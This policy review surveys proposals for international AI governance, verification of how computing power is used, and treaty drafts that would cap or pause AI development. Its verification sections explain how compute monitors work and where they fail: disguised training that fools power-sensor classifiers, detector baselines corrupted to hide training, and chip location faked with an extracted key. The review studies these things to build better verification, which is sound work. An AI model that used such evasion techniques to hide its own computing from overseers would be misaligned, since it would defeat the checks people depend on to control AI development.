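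This evidence suggests that existing capabilities would be harder to keep from outsiders than the next ones. Training a frontier model still takes far more chips than smugglers are known to have moved, so a club could stay ahead if every member guarded its models. But any member that published a frontier model would undo the others' efforts. China would therefore have to stop its companies from publishing their best models, and give up a cheap way of spreading Chinese technology abroad.

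### An "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that neither denial nor traditional arms control will work for AI. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, and they use rockets as an example. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space launchers remained above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Governments made those choices for their own reasons, but they could deliberately make similar choices about AI.

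Cartel members might put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips and separate networks, and require it to leave a record of its reasoning that people can follow. They would audit one another's systems. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards before they could receive military AI or security guarantees from a member.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Some would want to sell to governments that buy only certified products. Others would fear being shut out, as American chemical firms did when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, also began as a way to keep commercial competition fair and took on non-proliferation later.

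A state with something to hide, however, would leave out the watermark. To catch it, auditors would have to search civilian data centres for unmarked military systems, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves argue that states will not tolerate such searches. They accept that the cartel could work only if a secret lead would be brief and bring little advantage, and if being first to AGI did not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. Under those conditions, the cartel might well stabilise ordinary military competition. But it would do little to stop a state from racing to build superintelligence if it expected the result to be decisive.

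Their case against denial also relies heavily on DeepSeek. They take its success as a sign that AI lacks choke points, but chipmaking still seems to be one, since Huawei's output of AI chips remains far below Nvidia's.

### Power, sovereignty and the states left out

A monopoly might end the race by creating something more powerful than any competitor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario, which it calls speculative, in which the first project to build superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. If this is even partly right, Emery-Xu and colleagues' hope that an international body would lack the military means to dominate anyone is little reassurance. A state that captured the body would be as dangerous as one that had won the race.

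Forethought proposes sharing control among democracies, each of which would demand checks because it would fear the others. Bostrom would rather divide power between a company and the government that regulates it. Both arrangements are probably safer than a secret national project, but checks take time. If a model began behaving dangerously, a board that needed two-thirds of its members to agree might act too late, so any member should be able to order a temporary halt. Non-proliferation leaves several centres of power rather than one, so the rivalry continues.

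Joint control also requires governments to give up more sovereignty. They would entrust part of their security to a body whose voting rules reflected the balance of power when it was founded. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that such rules become contested as power shifts. Intelsat dealt with this by setting a date for renegotiation, and Forethought proposes doing the same. But if AGI had already transformed the balance of power by then, the strongest member would have little reason to give anything up.

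Countries outside the leading group have their own reasons to refuse a strict non-proliferation regime. Gomes cites research that found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. For most of the others, open-weight models are the main way to get AI that they control. Under a strict regime, they would have to rent AI from foreign companies, send their data abroad and risk losing access. Gomes warns that restrictions without a good alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He would leave weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them.

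The usual remedy is to share the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving excluded countries remote access to AI, and cite modelling in which some weaker states drop out of a race if they are guaranteed benefits. Forethought would reserve 10% of its project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive about 0.03% from the equal half. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 1% in total. These stakes could be worth a great deal if AGI transformed the economy, but they would give countries almost no influence over what the project built.

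### Conditions for each

Joint control requires an input that the members can control, such as advanced chips, and a leader that either depends on its partners or fears an accident more than losing its lead. The main rival has to take part, and both sides need a timetable for giving up their advantages in step, which the negotiators of 1946 never found. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states would consider a monopoly only if they shared an acute interest in ending the competition, but that one could also emerge by itself if the largest project kept pulling ahead.

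Non-proliferation requires less of the leading powers at the start than joint control does. They must make it a priority for many years, protect their models from theft and stop publishing the most dangerous ones. Outsiders must be able to get most of the benefits of AI without holding the models or the chips. That will be hard if the chips needed for dangerous systems are the same ones that an ordinary modern economy depends on.

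The danger of competition among the members must also level off, as it did with nuclear weapons. That could happen with AI if developers learned to make one class of systems safe and if riskier systems offered only slightly more power. If riskier systems continued to offer large gains, the members would keep racing unless they also accepted limits on themselves.

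## Verifying what computing power is used for

Rivals that agree to limit their AI development need to check each other's compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the rule that any computing power large enough to break an agreement must be supervised. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work.) They divide this work into checking the facilities that a state declares, tracking new chips, and finding capacity that a state has hidden. They leave open who would run such a system, so some of the observers in this table come from other proposals.

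| Task | What observers look at | Who observes | What would count as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check declared facilities | Records of workloads, network traffic, power use and the chips themselves | Inspectors from an international body or the rival state, using sensors they control | Work that the agreement forbids or the operator did not declare |
| Track new chips | Factory output, sales and shipping records, serial numbers, chip locations | Inspectors at factories, exporters, auditors and customs officers | A chip that never reaches a monitored facility, or that leaves one |
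| Find hidden capacity | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records, reports from insiders | Mainly national intelligence services | An undeclared site, or group of sites, above the agreed size |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that they focus mainly on declared facilities. Inspectors have the most to work with there, but even a perfect check of declared data centres proves little if a state can train its models elsewhere.

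### Declarations and inspectors

Checks on a known data centre begin with the operator's register of what its chips do, which inspectors then test for accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach as "compute accounting". The operator must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, a data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 34 million of them were used, at most 2 million remain for secret work.

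Recent proposals for slowing down American companies work the same way. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier developers report how much compute they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log the type, user, model, data and chip-hours of its workloads. Dean and Larsen think basic logging would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

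Even an error of that size at each site can add up to a lot of unexplained computing when a state has many chips. If a state declared 2 million chips, a 6% error could hide the work of 120,000. That is more than the 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example of states A and B, which were enough to train a decisive system in a year. This is a worst case, since the unexplained hours would be scattered over many machines and hard to combine into one training run.

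Inspectors can make the most basic checks without new technology. They visit a data centre, count its chips, compare the serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they allowed physical access, though access may also reveal things to a rival that the agreement does not cover. Inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged an inspection to cover it up. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be.

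If inspectors cannot determine what a group of chips is doing, they can insist that the operator turn the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the last resort that makes verification solvable even if every more sophisticated method fails. Shutdown is very disruptive, because the same chips may be serving hospitals and businesses, so better verification methods are useful mainly because they let permitted work continue.

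### Repeating the work and recording the traffic

Inspectors can check what computing power was used for by repeating some of the work. They choose a declared workload at random, the operator supplies the code and data, and a separate data centre reruns part of the workload. If the results match, the operator probably did what it declared. Both sides must trust the separate data centre not to leak the operator's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Large AI computations can also vary slightly from one run to the next, so the inspectors must decide how much difference to accept.

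Inspectors who rerun work can check only what the operator has chosen to declare. To detect undeclared work, they need records that the operator cannot alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would make such records from network traffic. It uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If someone changes the data later, its hash will be different.

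1. The device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, and calculates hashes of the data that pass through.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. A secure facility checks that the data match the hashes, and that the declared work would have produced them.

The inspectors need to check only a small part of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, then

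P(at least one false record found) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records misreported, not on the volume of traffic. Catching an operator who misreports one record in ten thousand with the same confidence would take about 32,000 checks.

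With this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything that reaches the inspectors, so the operator can see that they receive only hashes. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving a data centre, but it would not directly prevent the work itself. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure that there are no other ways out.

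How much inspectors need to know depends on what the agreement allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two aims. Inspectors might confirm that chips are doing only *inference*, which means running approved models that have already been trained. Or they might confirm that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting nearly all available effort into the inference-only approach, although it could support a pause on training.

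An inference-only rule has the advantage that engineers can partly build it into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would then check the cables rather than the code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

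### Telling training from other work

Sensors offer another kind of evidence, because a chip's use of electricity depends on what it is doing. During training, a chip repeatedly updates the model, which it does not do during inference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include sensors in a six-layer scheme, alongside network taps, partial reruns and programmes for whistleblowers.

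Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort recordings into types. Each team then tried to disguise training so its classifier would miss it.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
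|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Built into the chip, with nine readings such as power and temperature every second | An inspector's probe around the chip's power cables |
| Chips | Nine types of Nvidia chip | One Nvidia H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404, including 421 of disguised training | 930, plus 680 of disguised training |
| Question | Is this training? | Is this training, inference or something other than AI? |
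| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, on models new to the classifier |
| Result against the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

The overall figures are nearly the same, although Rahman and Tajdari covered far more kinds of hardware and Gargiulo and Kulp had to distinguish three kinds of work. Both classifiers handled most disguises well but did much worse on a few previously unseen ones. Gargiulo and Kulp restored their results by adding a rule that detects a sign of training they already knew the disguise left behind, so the rule may help less against a disguise nobody has thought of yet.

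The bigger difference is who controls the sensor. Built-in readings are cheap to collect and reveal nothing about a model's contents, but a state that owns the chips could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs hardware that protects them from tampering. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem but requires access to the building, and probably a permanent presence there.

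Disguising a training run also slowed it by between 28% and 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. A run that would normally take six months would take roughly eight to twenty months, which would give inspectors more time to find it by other means.

False alarms could be a problem even with an accurate classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of innocent workloads as training. At that rate, 10,000 innocent workloads would produce about 300 false alarms to investigate.

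### Kimpson's experiment

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and treats everything else as suspicious, whereas a classifier has to learn what forbidden work looks like. If the agreement requires the operator to declare all its work, inspectors need only detect that a chip is doing undeclared work.

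Kimpson attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Kimpson trained a detector on recordings of this work. The detector then scored overlapping five-second stretches of new activity by how unusual each one was. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for suspicion, and an alarm started when three of five successive stretches scored above it.

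In the main test, on a separate day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, within declared work. The recording cut four of them short, and the detector caught all of the remaining 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In separate recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of stretches containing forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

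The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and generated replies for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was generating replies, but that period was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large data centre with a detector on every chip, since 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips, and Kimpson did not test a sensor that covered more than one.

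The experiment was also much simpler than a real inspection. The model had only 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the models in Gargiulo and Kulp's study had 4 to 21 billion. A commercial operator might serve many models to users whose demands change by the hour, and inspectors would need recordings of all this work. The disguises were fixed in advance, with no opponent studying the detector and adapting to it. They also left out the type that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies.

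The method depends heavily on the baseline, the recordings of permitted work from which the detector learns. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that at once. A corrupted baseline is more dangerous because it can leave them with no sign that anything is wrong. If the operator trains a model while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the detector may learn to classify training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work.

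Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the recordings from which the detector learned what was normal. The detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors can guard against this by running known training to see whether the alarm goes off. The faulty detector flagged 0.17% of such training, while the working one flagged 100%. But this test does not expose every corrupted baseline, so inspectors would also have to watch the operator while making the recordings. The recordings should cover several days, because a detector with a baseline from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

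An alarm shows only that the work differs from the declaration. The detector's alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### Measuring how much work a chip has done

Sensors are less useful for showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the maximum amount of hidden computing that power readings could not rule out, assuming the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. With power readings alone, the maximum was 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, so the readings would rule out very little. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the maximum fell to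 5.9% of capacity.

Power readings and reruns are therefore much more effective together, because reruns show how much energy the declared work should need and the readings show whether the chip used more. In a later study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) applied a related idea to the power supply of a whole data centre and could detect training hidden within declared inference. This would need far fewer sensors than a probe on every chip, but so far the evidence comes from simulated data.

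### Following new chips from the factory

Chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of sites could count the chips as they came off the production line, then follow them through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.

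Koopmanschap and Barten would also have states normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the system, and would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They think these measures would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt all production if tracking failed. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

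Chips become harder to track once they are on sale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server makers or from distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that auditors could not follow the paperwork for every chip. They examine methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Several of these methods would also help with a treaty.

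One verification method is to have a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method costs little and reveals only a general location, but it does not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip that proves the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location.

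Auditors could also ask owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who had sold them could not comply. Avellar and Grunewald rate both this method and timing the replies as highly effective, though nobody yet uses either to enforce export controls. They suggest timing as the routine check, with video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

Even these methods need staff, and the American agency that enforces export controls has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not be enough. They would therefore leave much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. It is unclear whether China would accept findings from auditors accredited by the US government.

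### How far China's own chips change the picture

The narrow supply chain runs mainly through Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so chips that China makes for itself could escape much of this tracking. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that these chips make up a small share of the world's supply.

But a small share of the total could still be enough for a secret project. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, Huawei would produce up to 400,000 at the 4% rate forecast for 2026 and about 100,000 at the 1% rate possible by 2028. Even the lower figure equals state B's hidden stock. Verification therefore depends mainly on whether inspectors can count China's chips.

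Export controls can keep Chinese chip output low, but they do not give anyone the right to count it. An agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories, or strong evidence that those factories had closed. In return, China would presumably want to monitor TSMC's production lines in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically sufficient, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part.

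Time may also be short. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chipmaking will not stay this concentrated for long. The most ambitious devices, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to be useful. That adds up to five and a half to eight years, by which time China may make many more chips of its own. Factory inspectors could start work without these devices.

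### Finding hidden capacity

Unlike the other tasks, searching for hidden computing capacity does not require the inspected state's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. States can use satellites and other *national technical means* with little or no access to the country they are watching, as they did to monitor Cold War arms treaties.

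Outsiders can identify some large AI data centres from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres containing about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. The other 85% are not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities that it could confirm from public information.

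Finding out who owns the chips is easier. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is ten times the hidden stock in the example of states A and B.

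Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. Such a site gives off so much heat that it needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is about eight times the 10-megawatt threshold. That threshold comes largely from a single open-source study by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every data centre above it in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper images and other sources.

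Electricity records can help, though utilities would have to share them. The records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw large amounts of power around the clock. Whistleblowers and interviews may be a better source. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective and note that inspectors have long relied on them.

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say this is one of the least certain parts of their analysis.

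### Why detection is the first to fail

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so an agreement that covers dangerous systems must apply to smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten define the *enforcement breaking point* as the threshold at which a measure stops working, and ask which of the three tasks will reach it first.

The following table combines their figures with a simple projection. The projection starts with a training run that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and assumes that this number halves every six months, the rate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cited for image recognition.

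| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Power use | Visibility from above | Data centres worldwide at least this large | Years until the training run would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large, distinctive cooling equipment | 335–1,325 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual | 10,000–30,000 | 5.0 |

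Frontier AI may not follow this rate, and the counts of data centres are rough estimates. Still, the table shows why the search quickly gets harder as sites shrink. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them. One proposed agreement would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which are too small for any satellite to find.

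Lower thresholds are less of a problem for the other two tasks, because inspectors already know that the chips exist. A camera or a current sensor works much the same way whether a training run needs 100,000 chips or 1,000, and inspectors can count chips at the factory whatever the threshold. The work becomes more expensive as more sites fall under the agreement, and eventually someone might be able to build a small secret factory. But that factory would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centres inspectors would then be looking for.

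Scher and Thiergart add that better methods of distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so finding only the largest sites will not be enough. They would therefore rather track chips than look for secret buildings.

Good tracking would also make the search for hidden chips more manageable. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a state can hide only chips it obtained before tracking began, and that stock would shrink as chips wore out. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips whose location nobody can confirm, which supports Barnett and Scher's call to begin early.

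### What works today

Interest in these tools grew quickly in 2026. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed verification because none of them could credibly slow down alone.

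Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects to build working hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm that also supplied the equipment for Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is fitting racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more informative than a developer's own demonstration. Both projects are still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Cankaya and colleagues' network device exists only as a design, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

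Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most necessary for a treaty are the least developed. Billing records from cloud companies and rough monitoring of power use are ready now. Secure meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved still need research. Ansari argues that such devices need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

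Researchers are more optimistic about verification as a whole than about most individual tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Some of these agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need a major investment in new equipment. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Both conclusions depend on governments being willing to pay for verification and let inspectors in.

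An agreement made today would therefore be crude. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who stresses that he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that an immediate pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make an agreement much cheaper to keep by letting the data centres reopen for permitted work, but they would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

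## Treaties that cap or pause AI development, and their enforcement

Inspectors can report that a state has broken a limit, but somebody has to set the limit, judge the evidence and decide on a response. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is an example of a complete agreement. It bans the weapons, assigns inspections to an organisation in The Hague, and lets member states recommend sanctions or take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

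Two groups have worked out agreements for AI in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty, drafted for MIRI, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development instead.

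### What the MIRI draft would ban

Article I of the draft treaty commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so under Article II the parties presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and an accuser does not have to prove intent.

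Article IV limits the number of arithmetic operations that can be used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods | 7 days to 2 years |
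| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than 2 years |

The agreement bans further training of models that existed before it once that training reaches 10²³ operations. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times the banned amount. People could go on using existing models, partly because nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

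A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, so inspectors could not wait for a suspicious run before intervening. Articles V to VII therefore control the chips. Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility or place the existing site under monitoring. Owners keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

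Article VIII also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s could complete in a week. The draft would ban or supervise work on more efficient training and better AI chips, while leaving most applied research free. Each state would have an agency to enforce these rules, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

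The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the draft treaty to verify. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but millions of people know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. In the United States, the restrictions would also face a constitutional challenge. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech.

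### Who would apply the rules

Article III gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, which must act by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections. In an emergency, it could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Other states would have little say, because the Council could amend the treaty without their votes. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence and because members could keep AI chips. Taiwan, where most of these chips come from, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

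### From suspicion to force

If American satellites found a building in China that looked like an undeclared AI data centre, Articles X to XII would govern the dispute.

1. The United States notifies China, the director-general and the Council. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain the building within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
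3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require China to give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. Individual states can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a state can take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

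As a Council member, China could veto the inspection and then the finding that it had broken the treaty, and it has another veto in the Security Council. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule would make little sense for a council of two, but the draft could deny a vote to the state under suspicion.

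The United States could still act alone. Article XII of the draft lets any party take protective actions on credible evidence, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles have hit one of its data centres. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not accept a strike against a distant threat as self-defence.

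Between the two leading powers, enforcement would look a lot like MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, but with better information and an earlier red line. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, recommended an earlier red line in his criticism of MAIM. The treaty would be much stronger against a smaller country. Washington and Beijing would have no reason to veto action against a third state that threatened them both, and could cut off its chips and trade long before considering force.

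Denying chips to China might also have some effect. Treaty parties could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, so China would gain access to Nvidia's best products by signing and could lose it by cheating. The United States already restricts those sales, which leaves it less to withhold as a punishment. The penalty would also weaken as Huawei's output grew. China supplies none of the advanced chips that American companies depend on, so it would need another form of pressure, such as withholding rare-earth minerals.

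A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but under Article XV it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that was leaving to race to develop AI would presumably refuse, and the others would again have to rely on sanctions and force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or they could keep important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

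### Plan A: slow down, pause, restart

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026. In announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stressed that it was a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, the United States and China sign the agreement in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the plan, states declare their computing power and pause training, then resume under new rules. Companies slowly improve their models until they match top human experts. In 2035 development pauses at that level, and researchers use large numbers of these models to work on alignment. Development restarts in 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved.

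| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Size of training runs | What AI can do, and how fast computing power grows |
| AI research | Banned or supervised if it advances general AI | Open to everyone |
| Who applies the rules | A US–China council and a technical body | Each state regulates its own companies, and other states verify |
| Response to a serious breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Destruction of the offender's computing power, which it can answer in kind |
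| End | When alignment methods have a long record of success | 2040, if alignment is ready |

According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A has no single global regulator. Governments may find that easier to accept than a new international authority. But other states would have to judge whether American regulators had been too lenient with an American company. The limit of "top human expert" is also much vaguer than a number of operations, so two governments could run the same tests and disagree in good faith about whether a model had exceeded it.

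The plan also allows far more hardware. The United States could have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, while the whole world has about 20 million frontier AI chips today. If the agreement collapsed, a stock that large would make the resulting race very fast. The intended safeguard is *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which each side can destroy the other's computing power.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the scenario lacks a procedure for settling disagreements before anyone resorts to that weapon, and asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The objection is fair. The MIRI draft's deadlines and inspections may be too easy to veto, but they give an accused government an alternative to making threats. Plan A could adopt them without changing its main terms.

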